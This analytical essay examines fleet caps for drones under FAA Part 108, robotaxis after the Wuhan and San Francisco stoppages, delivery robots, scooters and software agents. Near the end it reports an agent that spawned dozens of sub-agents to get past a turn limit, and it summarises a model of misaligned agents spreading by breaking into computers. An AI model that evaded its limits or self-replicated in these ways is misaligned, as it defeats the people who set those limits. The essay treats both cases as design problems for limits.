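In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would replace most case-by-case waivers with standing rules for flights beyond visual line of sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final rule was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline. The numbers below come from the proposal and could change in the final rule.

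The drones would mostly fly themselves. A flight coordinator could tell one to change altitude or return to base but could not steer it (Sloane, 2025, *Matt Sloane Read the Entire FAA Part 108 NPRM*). An operator would need either a permit, which the FAA could issue quickly, or a certificate, which would require a longer review and closer supervision.

| | Permit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Active drones, package delivery | Up to 100 | Can exceed 100 |
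| Active drones, agriculture, surveying or civic work | Up to 25 | Can exceed 25 |
| Maximum weight of a delivery drone | 55 pounds | 110 pounds |
| Population below | Categories 1 to 3 | All five categories |
| Safety management system | Not required | Required |

A safety management system is a formal process for finding hazards and checking that the remedies work. Permits for training and demonstrations would also allow 25 drones, and a recreational permit would allow one. Permits for test flights would have no fleet limit but would cover only very sparsely populated areas.

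The proposal counts "active aircraft", meaning drones that an operator uses and has listed on its permit application. In *Comments BVLOS DOT Letter*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2025) asks the FAA to let operators draw on a larger pool of registered drones, so that they don't have to notify the agency whenever one goes in for repair. Under a limit of 100 listed drones, a delivery company whose drones each spend a quarter of the day in the air would have only about 25 flying at a typical moment. If the limit applied to the pool's drones in flight instead, the same company could have 100 up at once.

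Staffing may limit a fleet before either number does. Sloane reports that each person would control only one drone until standards exist for controlling more, and that the FAA would consider exceptions case by case. A company with 100 listed drones and ten flight coordinators could therefore fly only ten drones at once unless it got an exception.

### What happens above 100 drones

A company can operate more than 100 delivery drones if it obtains a certificate, which subjects it to stricter oversight. The threshold applies to each company separately, so ten companies with 100 drones each could fly 1,000 over the same suburb without any of them needing a certificate.

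The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* treats fleet size as a source of risk, alongside an aircraft's size, weight and speed. It does not explain why the threshold is 100 aircraft for deliveries and 25 for most other work.

The expected number of crashes is a weak reason to limit drones by company. If each drone flies 1,000 hours a year and has one serious failure every 100,000 hours, 1,000 drones will have ten failures a year on average, whether one company flies them all or ten companies fly 100 each. A better reason is that a faulty update or poor maintenance can affect many of a company's drones at once, and a limit of 100 restricts how many one lightly supervised operator can bring down. The limit doesn't provide this protection if all ten companies fly the same defective model.

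#### Objections to the number

NBAA (2025), a business aviation association with more than 11,000 member companies, told the FAA that classifying operators by fleet size "is ineffective and seems random". Its example is a company that uses 30 drones to inspect towers on its own land. The company would need a certificate because its fleet exceeds 25 drones, although few people could be hurt if one fell. NBAA wants the FAA to classify operators by the complexity of their operations instead.

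Other critics object to the sudden jump in requirements. In *Grounded or Cleared for Takeoff*, Zoldi describes an industry meeting where speakers warned that one extra drone could move a company into a far more demanding set of rules, which could discourage growth. One participant had needed 16 months to get a certificate under the existing air carrier rules, which was considered fast. A company that wins a contract requiring twice as many drones may not be able to wait that long.

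Suppose a certificate required for fleets of more than 100 drones adds $400,000 a year to a company's costs, and each extra drone earns $10,000. The company would need more than 40 extra drones to profit from getting the certificate, so a company with work for 120 drones would stay at 100, while one with work for 200 would apply. Regulators could reduce this bunching at the threshold by phasing in the requirements, for instance by requiring a training programme at 50 drones and a full safety management system at 150.

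Requiring a certificate above a certain fleet size gives companies a reason to split. Two subsidiaries with 100 drones each could avoid a certificate that one company with 200 would need, unless the regulator treats them as a single operator.

These objections come mostly from businesses that would bear the cost, and none includes accident data by fleet size. NBAA's example is still persuasive, because two fleets of 30 can pose very different risks. But a count is easy to check, whereas operators and regulators could disagree about whether an operation is complex. A regulator could keep the trigger and exempt fleets that fly only over land closed to the public.

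### Limits that depend on the place

#### People on the ground

The proposal's five categories classify areas by the density of people on the ground, not of drones. The FAA would assign them using LandScan USA, a population dataset from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, according to Autonomy Global (2025). Category 1 is the most sparsely populated. Category 3 includes suburbs, where the FAA expects permit holders to make most of their deliveries, Supply Chain Dive reports. Flying over blocks of flats or major city centres would generally require a certificate. Permit holders doing civic work could enter those areas when someone's life was in imminent danger. No operator could fly over a large open-air crowd.

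Population is only one part of the risk. The expected number of people hit is roughly

crashes per flight hour × area hit × people per unit of area

A drone that crashes once every 100,000 hours and flies over areas with 5,000 people per square kilometre poses the same expected risk as a drone of equal size that crashes once every 10,000 hours and flies over areas with 500. Yet the categories would restrict the first drone more tightly. NBAA similarly complains that the categories reflect how bad a crash would be but ignore how likely it is. It adds that a single building could put a rural area in Category 4, and that the categories don't account for people being sheltered indoors.

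DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's review of the more than 3,000 comments on the proposal, reports that drone companies wanted credit for parachutes, virtual boundaries and controlled sites. Other parts of the proposal, including design tests for aircraft, address the likelihood of a crash. But an operator that made its drones ten times safer than required would still face the same permit limit on where it could fly.

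#### Flights in one area

The closest thing to a local limit in Part 108 is the requirement that the FAA approve each operating area. An operator would have to give the FAA the area's boundaries and the approximate number of flights it plans there each day. The FAA could then consider how busy the area would become, although its fact sheet gives no maximum. DLA Piper quotes a coalition of operators that calls this step "another waiver system", and commenters asked for published criteria that operators could apply themselves. Such criteria would speed up approvals, but if each operator checked only its own flights, nobody would check the total number in the area.

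Delivery companies already face numerical limits under the existing air carrier rules. FAA (2024) describes an approval that allowed Causey Aviation Unmanned, which delivers around Granbury and Rowlett in Texas, to make up to 77 deliveries on an average day. DRONELIFE (2025) reports that a draft national environmental review set a threshold of 1,150 deliveries a day from each hub. The FAA based that threshold on noise, so it does not show how many drones can fly safely near a hub.

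The average number of drones in the air equals the number of deliveries per hour times the length of a round trip in hours. A hub with 1,150 deliveries spread evenly over 12 hours makes about 96 an hour, so if each round trip takes 20 minutes, it has about 32 drones in the air on average. Because the threshold is an annual average, the hub could make far more deliveries on busy days if it made fewer on quiet ones.

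The FAA signed the national environmental review on 28 July 2026, according to DroneXL. An application that fits the review, including its threshold, needs no new environmental review, while one that doesn't gets a further, narrower one. Neither route includes a public comment period, so a town has less opportunity to object than it had when the FAA reviewed each hub separately.

### Keeping flights apart

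Part 108 would manage crowding in the air mainly by planning flights in advance. Companies called automated data service providers would compare each proposed flight with other operators' planned flights, which is called strategic deconfliction. If two flights would be too close at the same time, an operator would have to change its route, altitude or departure time. During the flight, the system would alert the operator and nearby users if a drone left its planned path. An operator could use an outside provider or act as its own, subject to FAA approval.

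This kind of planning limits density without setting a maximum number of flights. As the air fills up, new flights have to wait longer or take longer routes, until no acceptable slot remains. How soon this happens depends on how much space each flight reserves. Suppose a drone flies five kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour and needs a corridor 100 metres wide. If it reserves the whole corridor for all five minutes, it occupies half a square kilometre at one altitude. If it reserves each kilometre only for the minute it needs, it occupies a tenth of a square kilometre at a time, so up to five times as many flights could fit.

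#### Estimating how many fit

A simple way to estimate capacity treats drones like molecules in a gas. Assume that N drones fly at one altitude over an area A, at the same speed v, in random directions. A conflict occurs when two would pass within a distance s of each other if neither turned. The average speed of one drone relative to another is 4v/π, so each drone meets others at a rate of

(N − 1) × 2s × (4v/π)/A

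If 100 drones flew over a city of 100 square kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour, with a required separation of 100 metres, each would have about 15 conflicts an hour, and the whole fleet would have about 756. Halving the fleet to 50 would cut the total by three-quarters, to 187.

To calculate a capacity from the formula, someone has to decide how many conflicts are acceptable. The next table assumes that each drone can safely handle five conflicts an hour by changing course.

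| Minimum separation | One altitude | Four altitudes, evenly filled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 33 drones | 132 drones |
| 50 metres | 66 drones | 264 drones |

The same airspace can hold 33 or 264 drones, depending on the separation and the number of altitudes. The real figure could be lower, because traffic concentrates around hubs and drones have to climb through other altitudes, or higher if planning removes most conflicts before take-off. In simulations by Metropolis, a European research project on dense urban air traffic, sorting aircraft into altitude layers by direction worked better than confining them to rigid tubes. Aircraft in such layers approach one another more slowly than they would if they flew in random directions, as in the formula.

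A designer could use an estimate like this as the capacity in the capacity-to-population ratio, but should state the separation it assumes. A regulator that wants room for more drones may do better to require more accurate navigation, so that drones can fly closer together, than to raise the permitted number and accept more conflicts.

#### Sharing the air with crewed aircraft

These estimates leave out crewed aircraft. Part 108 drones would stay at or below 400 feet, which Furchtgott-Roth argues keeps them at least 100 feet below most crewed aircraft. But crop-spraying aircraft fly much lower, averaging 38 feet above the ground while spraying and turning, according to flight logs cited by the National Agricultural Aviation Association. The association estimates that they fly 24.4 million miles a year at that height over US cropland alone. An airspace that can hold 100 drones on most days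 may hold far fewer when a field below is being sprayed.

The FAA also proposed that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position should give way to drones in some circumstances. After pilots objected, it reopened comments on this point in January 2026. Pilots must see a drone to give way to it, and the association cites research that found they have a less than 10% chance of spotting even a large one in time when flying at about 145 miles an hour, a typical spraying speed.

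### Europe's U-space

The EU's U-space regulation, which has applied since January 2023, regulates drones by airspace instead of by operator. A national government assesses the risks in a volume of air, designates it as U-space and sets the conditions for flying there. Service providers then identify drones over a network, tell operators about restricted zones, share traffic information and authorise flights.

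Before each flight, the operator submits the planned path and times. The provider checks them against flights already authorised and refuses the request if they conflict. Emergency and similar flights take priority, and providers handle other requests in the order they arrive.

The regulation sets no EU-wide maximum, but a government could cap simultaneous flights in a particular area as one of its conditions there. If the cap were 60, the sixty-first drone would have to wait, even if its operator owned no others. European planners also envisage a later service that would compare expected demand with an area's capacity and delay or reroute excess flights. Under Part 108, by contrast, the size of an operator's fleet could trigger closer supervision even when few drones were flying.

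The two approaches address different harms. A limit on flights in an airspace can prevent overload, but it doesn't show whether one company runs all 60 or whether they share a defect. A fleet threshold brings more scrutiny to the large operators whose mistakes would affect the most drones. A regulator worried about both harms could combine the two approaches.

### Why drone limits are enforceable

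A regulator can count drones because they have serial numbers, operators register them and commercial fleets need somewhere to take off. Part 108 would require operators to designate launch sites in advance and keep the public out of them, so an inspector could visit a site and count the aircraft. Operators would also have to record each flight's time, path and aircraft registration number, and report each drone's total flight hours. To hide a 101st drone under a 100-drone limit, a company would have to keep it out of all these records or give it another drone's identity.

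Remote identification, or Remote ID, provides a further check by having each drone broadcast an identifier, its position and speed, and the location of its control station or take-off point. US rules already require it for most drones that need registration, and Part 108 would too. A receiver can detect only broadcasts within range, so counting a city's drones would take many receivers. In U-space, drones also send their identity and position to a service provider over a network, which makes it easier to count every compliant drone in an area.

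Large fleets strain the registration system. NBAA says that some operators register thousands of drones at once and replace them often, and that giving each its own registration number would overwhelm the FAA's registry. It proposes using Remote ID serial numbers instead. The FAA could still count drones this way, as long as operators reported which ones they had retired.

Regulators also have a manageable number of companies to supervise. A delivery business needs a permit or certificate to operate legally, and losing it would ground the fleet, so the business risks more by cheating than it would gain from a few extra drones. Someone who flies an unregistered drone with its Remote ID switched off has no permit to lose. Fleet limits therefore work best on commercial operators, and police need other ways to find drones that their owners want to hide.

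Even for commercial fleets, an accurate count depends on reliable data. AOPA (2025), an association of aircraft owners and pilots, objects that the proposal lacks specific means of enforcing the 400-foot limit and enough detail on overseeing data providers. It also asks for rules against conflicts of interest. An operator that acts as its own provider would supply much of the evidence about its own flights, so the FAA would need to compare that evidence with Remote ID broadcasts and inspections. Software agents are much harder to identify because they have no launch site or painted serial number.

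## How cities and regulators limit robotaxis and delivery robots

Cities often cap shared scooters and sometimes cap delivery robots. Governments mostly control robotaxis (driverless taxis) through licences, which set where a company may operate and sometimes how many cars it may run. When many robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, the harm depended on where the cars stopped and how quickly people could help them, as well as on how many there were.

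### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese internet company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some cars stopped on ring roads and expressways, where other vehicles rear-ended several of them, but nobody was injured.

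Reuters (2026) cites a traffic police officer who said at least 100 cars stopped, while Carscoops (2026) gives about 200. Baidu had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan in late 2024, so roughly a tenth of the fleet stopped, or a fifth on the higher estimate.

Some passengers got out after about ten minutes, but others waited nearly two hours. One saw a message promising staff within five minutes, pressed the SOS button when nobody came, and reached an agent who said the passenger could leave the car (FintecDaily, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*, 2026). Another had to call more than 20 times to reach customer service (凤凰网, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026). A third spent nearly two hours on a trip that should have taken 20 minutes (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026). Unlocked doors did little to help people stranded among fast-moving traffic. Police and Apollo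 Go staff had everyone out by the early hours of 1 April (TechNode, 2026).

The cause remains unconfirmed. Police suspected a "system failure", and Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish its findings, but by September Baidu had still not explained the fault or its repairs. There are two unofficial accounts:

- The cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety routine that made them stop where they were. This version appears in 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026).
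- Baidu's engineers ordered the cars to stop and collect data. Carscoops attributes this to an unnamed source.

The remedy depends on which account is right. If the cars lost their connection, they need to be able to reach a safe place without it. If engineers sent a bad command, Baidu could send future commands to a few cars first. Either way, a single failure affected many cars at once, and a smaller fleet would have shortened the longest waits because the same recovery crews would have had fewer cars to reach.

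Stopping is usually a sensible precaution when one robotaxi can't determine how to proceed on a quiet street, but a hundred robotaxis stopping on a ring road can block traffic and cause collisions. Keeping the fleet off expressways might therefore have prevented more harm than halving its size.

### China's licence freeze

*Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (Wang and Woo, 2026) reports that three Chinese ministries told local governments in mid-April to find and correct problems in their road-testing programmes. Carscoops, citing Nikkei Asia, adds that officials told eight leading companies to inspect their own operations.

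On 29 April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new autonomous vehicle permits, which prevented companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting pilot projects or entering new cities (Parashuraman, 2026, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*). Reuters could not verify the report, and the ministries it contacted did not respond. Baidu's Wuhan service had already stopped, but Pony.ai and WeRide said they were operating normally.

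Their fleets also grew that spring. Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) gives these approximate figures:

| Company | Late March | Later count | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeRide, within China | 800 cars | 1,000 by the end of April | 25% |
| Pony.ai | 1,450 cars | 1,700 by 24 May | 17% |

WeRide's increase ended at about the time Bloomberg reported the freeze, so most of it may have come earlier. Pony.ai's figures cover several weeks of the freeze, but they don't show when or where its cars entered service. Companies may also have used permits they already held. A company with permits for 500 cars and only 400 in service could still add 100 during a halt to new permits. A regulator that wants to stop fleets from growing has to limit the number of cars in service.

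#### The return of licences

Chinese cities began issuing robotaxi permits again in July, after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (The Star, 2026). Company announcements support this account. The self-driving company Momenta said on 21 July that it had permission to test robotaxis in Shenzhen (Gasgoo, *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License*, 2026). In October, the carmaker Xpeng announced a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou (China Economic Review, *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng*, 2026).

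Apollo Go returned more slowly in Wuhan than in some other cities. By late June it was operating again in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen (王, 2026, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*). In early August, customers could book cars again in three Wuhan districts. FintecDaily describes a partial service that avoided the busy centre and left some customers with long waits. This arrangement limits the damage from another stoppage, whether Baidu or the city chose it.

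China has not replaced the freeze with a published national limit on fleet size, and neither the government nor the companies have published a full list of conditions for the new permits. The main national measure is a mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires simulation, track and road tests, and safety management throughout a vehicle's life, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

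The June draft of the standard addressed the suspected Wuhan fault directly. 王 reports that if communications or remote assistance fail, the car must respond safely using its own systems. The effect will depend on what inspectors accept as safe, because stopping in the middle of a lane would repeat the problem that pulling over would largely solve. The government has also proposed a road safety law that would set out the responsibilities of autonomous vehicle manufacturers, according to the OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026).

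The freeze delayed new licences by about three months and gave regulators time for a review. It did not reduce the fleets already operating outside Wuhan, so it offered little protection against a similar stoppage in another city. Passengers in Wuhan also lost a cheap service, which had charged 4 to 16 yuan for a ten-kilometre ride, compared with 18 to 30 in an ordinary taxi. However, some drivers told 王 that traffic flowed better without the robotaxis.

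### San Francisco's blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Many robotaxis run by Waymo stopped in or near the affected junctions. There is no reliable public count of how many were stopped at once.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. After the blackout, Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge in requests had delayed the replies. Gizmodo (2026) also attributes the stoppage to the request system. The blackout affected many cars at the same time, and their requests overloaded the group of people they all relied on.

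A cap on the number of cars can help when a power failure leaves junctions dark. Suppose 800 cars each reach a dark junction every four minutes and ask for help one time in ten. Staff then receive 20 requests a minute, and if they can answer only 15, cars start to queue. With 400 cars, staff would receive ten requests a minute and could keep up. Halving how often each car asks would have the same effect without removing any cars, provided they could cross safely. Waymo took this approach with a software update that gives cars information about power failures so that they can proceed more decisively.

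The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services in the state, said it was looking into the stoppage. A state law passed in 2024 and in force since July 2026 lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Such an order in effect sets a temporary local cap of zero, but it can't clear an area of cars that are unable to move.

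### California's cap on Cruise

California has also limited the number of active robotaxis directly. On 10 August 2023, the commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour, with no fleet limit. The next night, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise said this happened because a music festival had overloaded the mobile network. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine.

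The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Cruise could have at most 50 driverless cars in operation by day, when the streets were busier, and 150 at night. Cars in depots did not count toward the limit.

On 2 October, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Halving a fleet roughly halves the opportunities for such an accident but does not improve how each car responds. The cap may have reduced crowding and the size of any further stoppage, but it lasted only about two months, too short a time to measure either effect.

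The Cruise accident also complicates the Wuhan remedy, because a car has to know that nobody is underneath it before it pulls over.

### The federal limit on exempted vehicles

The best-known US cap on driverless cars applies to vehicles whose designs don't meet federal safety standards. These standards assume that a car has a human driver, and some require equipment, such as mirrors, that a driverless vehicle may not need. A manufacturer can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, for an exemption. The usual route allows each manufacturer at most 2,500 exempted vehicles in any 12 months, and each exemption lasts up to two years.

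The federal limit of 2,500 vehicles a year applies only to robotaxis that need an exemption from safety standards. Waymo built its main fleet from ordinary cars with steering wheels and pedals, which meet the standards, so it could grow past 2,500 without an exemption. Because the limit applies to vehicles added each year rather than the total in use, a company that renewed its exemption and kept each vehicle for five years could have 12,500 exempt vehicles on the road, all of them in one city if the state allowed it.

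The federal limit is therefore a poor tool against congestion. It makes more sense as a restriction on exposure to an unproven design, since the regulator can collect evidence while few vehicles are in use. In 2020, the regulator granted the delivery company Nuro a two-year exemption for up to 5,000 small driverless vehicles and required regular reports on their operation.

Manufacturers argue that the limit makes purpose-built vehicles unprofitable. If a company spends $500 million developing a vehicle, the development cost is $100,000 per vehicle when it can sell only 5,000, and $5,000 when it can sell 100,000. General Motors stopped work on the Origin, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, in 2024, partly because it was unclear whether regulators would approve the vehicle.

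In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the limit in stages to 100,000, but the Senate never passed it. A House bill in early 2026 proposed raising the limit from 2,500 to 90,000 a year. The regulator also promised in 2025 to decide on exemptions within months instead of years. A limit of 90,000 a year would no longer keep a new design rare while regulators learned about it. Raising the limit in stages, and requiring safety evidence at each stage, would preserve more of that benefit.

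### Delivery robots on pavements

Delivery robots move slowly and weigh far less than cars, so the usual complaint is that they obstruct pedestrians, especially people who use wheelchairs or cannot see the robots. San Francisco set one of the strictest limits in December 2017. It allowed three robots per company and nine citywide, for testing only, confined them to industrial areas, and required a person nearby. These limits made crowding almost impossible, but they also left almost no way to run a delivery business.

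Boston has since stated a limit on how many robots may operate at once, while Chicago has run a pilot with no fleet limit. Without a limit, Chicago can learn how a larger service affects its pavements, but it may find it harder to stop growth that residents dislike.

A citywide cap can also leave too many robots on the streets where people encounter them. In the invented town with 200 robots on 50 kilometres of pavement, the average density is four per kilometre. If half of them wait for orders along two kilometres of restaurants, the density there is 50 per kilometre, or one every 20 metres. Cutting the fleet to 100 would still leave one every 40 metres if half of the remaining robots waited there. A limit of ten per kilometre on the restaurant streets would address the complaint without restricting robots in the rest of the town.

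### What cities learned from shared scooters

Rental scooters raise a similar problem, although they are not agents. Private companies profit from each extra vehicle, but it takes up pavement that everyone shares. After companies left thousands of scooters on American streets in 2018, many cities introduced permits with fleet caps.

| City and year | Scooters allowed |
|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2018 | 625 for each of two companies, with a possible later increase |
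| Chicago, 2019 | 250 for each of ten companies |
| Los Angeles, 2019 | 3,000 per company, plus up to 7,500 in disadvantaged areas |
| Chicago, 2020 | 3,333 for each of three companies |
| Paris, 2020 | 5,000 for each of three companies |

Chicago quadrupled its total number of scooters between its two pilots and cut the number of companies from ten to three. The city had fewer companies to supervise, but a fault at one of them could affect 13 times as many scooters. The extra allowance in Los Angeles addressed a different weakness of a simple cap. A company with a fixed number of scooters tends to put them where it earns most, so poorer districts may get none.

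#### Caps that rise with performance

Some cities let successful companies expand. Santa Monica's 2018 pilot adjusted each company's fleet limit according to how often people used its vehicles. Suppose such a rule requires an average of three rides per scooter per day. A company with 1,000 scooters and 4,000 daily rides could expand to 1,333 scooters and still meet the requirement, even if the extra scooters attracted no new riders. With only 2,000 daily rides, the same company would have to shrink to about 667.

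This kind of cap removes idle scooters that take up space. But ridership measures demand, and a company can raise ridership by crowding the busiest pavements with scooters. A city worried about obstruction would do better to base increases in a company's cap on how rarely its scooters block pavements or how quickly it moves badly parked ones.

A cap on rental scooters in Paris did not satisfy most of the people who later voted on whether to keep them. The city cut the total from about 20,000 to 15,000, chose three companies to run them, and introduced parking bays and lower speed limits. In a referendum in April 2023, 89% of voters still chose to end the service, although fewer than one in twelve registered voters took part. The scooters were gone by September.

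Another weakness of a performance-based cap for robotaxis is that months of quick recoveries and few collisions reveal little about a rare fault that stops many cars at once. Apollo Go had run driverless cars in Wuhan since August 2022, and the stoppage in March 2026 was the first mass shutdown of robotaxis reported in China, according to The Republic. A cap that rose with everyday performance would probably have let the fleet grow for those three and a half years. Before each increase, a city could also require the company to cut the cloud connection to a group of cars on a closed road and check that every car gets out of the way.

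## Choosing what to count, setting the ceiling and sharing it out

Anyone designing a cap on agents has to decide what to count, how many to allow, who gets the places and when to change the limit. Deciding what to count comes first, because operators tend to increase whatever the rule leaves uncounted.

### The unit

One agent that takes 1,000 actions a minute puts as much load on a website as 100 agents that take ten each. A cap of 50 agents would admit the single busy agent and turn away half of the slower ones, although the two loads are the same. A rule could use any of five units:

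| Unit | How an operator can get round it | Harm it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Instances (running copies) | Make each copy do more | Common shocks, if idle copies also do harm |
| Operators | Run more agents each, or set up subsidiaries | Collusion |
| Agents active at the same moment | Hand work to sub-agents that nobody counts | Common shocks and contagion |
| Actions per minute | Pack more into each action | Overload |
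| Computing power | Use a smaller model, or a computer elsewhere | Harm from large groups that pool their work |

Server overload depends on how many requests arrive, so actions per minute is the natural unit. A robot takes up pavement space whether it is working or waiting, so the number of robots present is a better unit there. For a common shock, the designer should count active agents that share a component, because a robot in its depot blocks nothing when its software fails. The same count suits contagion if each agent's contacts grow with the population. If they don't, a limit on contacts per agent is more effective. Collusion depends on how many independent operators set prices, so the rule needs to require a minimum number of them instead of setting a maximum.

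#### Sub-agents

An agent can get round a limit on its own activity by starting other agents. In an exploratory run that *Quine* (2026) describes, an agent had to search 1,000 files for unusual content but could take only eight turns. It started ten helpers, and some of those started 25 more between them, so 36 sessions shared the work. If each session had the same limit, together they could take 288 turns.

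A limit on sub-agents per agent only slows growth in the total number of agents. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents, allows five sub-agents at a time by default. If each of those could start five of its own, one agent would become 31 after two rounds.

A better rule counts sub-agents' usage against their parent's quota. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, a parent lends part of its budget to each sub-agent it starts. The software refuses any loan larger than what the parent has left, and the loan returns to the parent when the sub-agent retires. An agent with a quota of 1,000 actions could lend 90 to each of ten sub-agents and keep 100 for itself, and the group's total would remain 1,000. The guarantee that loans stay within the parent's budget covers one batch of loans at a time, so an operator would also need to check the total across the parent and all its descendants.

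Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count a controller and its internal sub-agents as one unit when they act as one system. The roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on one mathematical problem could therefore count as one, if a single controller directed them. This definition makes sense for counting independent decision-makers, but it would be a poor way to protect a server, which has to answer requests from every sub-agent.

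#### Computing power

Splitting an agent into ten does not avoid a limit on computing power if each part needs computing power of its own. But computing power is a poor measure of most harms. A pricing agent can collude using very little of it, and a small model can send as many requests as a large one.

It fits best where people worry about what a large group can achieve together. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a group's chance of success depends on the work its members pool. By that logic, 500 agents, each with double the usual computing budget, could do as much as 1,000 ordinary ones, but a cap on the number of agents would treat them the same as 500 ordinary ones.

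#### Licences or empty cars

New York's regulation of ride-hailing shows how much the choice of unit can matter. The number of for-hire vehicles in the city, including Uber and Lyft cars, grew from fewer than 40,000 in 2010 to over 120,000 in 2019. In August 2018 the city stopped issuing most new licences for them. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission and Department of Transportation's *Improving Efficiency and Managing Growth in New York's For-Hire Vehicle Sector* (2019) compared this licence cap with a cap on cruising, which would require each company's cars to be without passengers for less than 31% of their driving time in central Manhattan. The industry average was 41%. The table gives the forecast effects of each cap for the evening peak in 2020, compared with no action.

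| Policy | Hours driven in central Manhattan | Waiting time there | Waiting time elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence cap | −4% | +3% | +15% |
| Cruising cap | −21% | +11% | −3% |
| Both | −24% | +13% | +9% |

A licence lets a car drive anywhere in the city, so companies could keep their cars in Manhattan and let service worsen elsewhere. The cruising cap limited empty driving, which gave companies a reason to send idle cars to other districts. These figures come from an economic model, but they suggest that counting what causes the harm can achieve several times as much as counting vehicles.

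Companies can also manipulate a measure of activity. New York's minimum pay per trip depends partly on the share of logged-in time drivers spend without passengers. In mid-2024, ride-hailing companies locked drivers out of their apps to lower the payment, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2025 For-Hire Vehicle License Review*. A locked-out driver no longer counts as idle, but the car may still be on the street. An operator of software agents could similarly pause them for a second whenever the regulator took a count. Counting at random moments, or averaging over each minute, would make this harder.

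### The ceiling

One way to set a ceiling is to work out how large a failure people can clear up in time. Suppose that a city's crews can clear 20 stopped vehicles an hour, and the city accepts a blockage of two hours. The crews can then clear 40 vehicles in time, so a fleet that can stop all at once should not exceed 40:

ceiling = vehicles cleared per hour × hours of blockage accepted

If two suppliers' fleets fail independently, each could have 40 vehicles. If each fleet fails on one day in 1,000, both would fail on the same day only about once in a million days, leaving 80 stopped vehicles that would take four hours to clear. If the suppliers share a cloud service, one outage can stop both fleets, so they should have 40 vehicles in total. The same applies if they depend on one mobile network or if a power cut would strand both fleets. The San Francisco blackout, for example, might have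 stranded a second company's cars too.

Other facts about the city and the fleet change the result:

- **Delay.** If crews need half an hour to reach the first vehicle, they have only an hour and a half to work, and the ceiling falls to 30.
- **Vehicles that clear themselves.** If three-quarters of stopped cars can pull over safely without help, the crews have to deal with only a quarter, and the ceiling rises to 160. The city has to test this under the failure it fears, such as a cloud outage.
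- **Partial failures.** Between a tenth and a fifth of Baidu's fleet stopped in Wuhan. If a city assumed that a tenth of its own fleet could stop at once, it could allow 400 cars. If it assumed a fifth, it could allow 200. One incident is thin evidence for either fraction, so the cautious assumption is still that every car could stop.

The clearance rate of 20 an hour is invented. A city would have to measure its own rate in a drill, preferably in heavy traffic. It would also need a lower ceiling for places such as bridges, where even a few stopped cars do serious harm.

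#### A website

The same method works for a website whose operators know how much its servers and moderators can handle. Suppose that a forum's servers can answer 600 requests a second. The operators keep a fifth of that in reserve, and human users need 350 at the busiest time, which leaves 130 for agents. The forum's moderators can review 300 posts an hour, and 180 of those reviews go to human users' posts, which leaves 120 for agents' posts. Each agent may send two requests a second and publish 20 posts an hour, one of which normally needs review.

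The forum also has to plan for a bad update that makes all of the agents' posts need review. If it takes 15 minutes to notice and suspend the agents, each will have published five such posts. Moderators with four hours to clear the backlog could review 480 posts.

| What could be overwhelmed | Spare capacity | Demand per agent | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 130 requests a second | 2 a second | 65 agents |
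| Moderators on an ordinary day | 120 reviews an hour | 1 an hour | 120 agents |
| Moderators after a bad update | 480 reviews in four hours | 5 in total | 96 agents |

The lowest figure is the ceiling, so the forum can admit 65 agents. If it bought more servers, the ceiling would rise to 96. The limit of 96 applies only to agents that could fail together, so if the forum also used two models that failed independently, it could admit up to 96 agents on each. The ordinary review work would then limit the total to 120.

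Johnson points out that a designer can know the ratio of capacity to agents before deployment. To turn that ratio into a ceiling, the designer also needs to know the agents' rate of demand, as in the forum example.

#### Groups that could grow by themselves

Recovery capacity does little against agents that recruit more agents. Crawley and Tanaka ask how large a group of misaligned agents (those with goals their developers did not intend) must be to grow by breaking into computers and starting new agents there. In their model, N agents work together on each attempt and succeed with probability p(N). A success adds κ new agents for each existing one, but during each attempt the group loses a fraction μ of its agents to shutdowns or expired access. The group grows if κ × p(N) is greater than μ.

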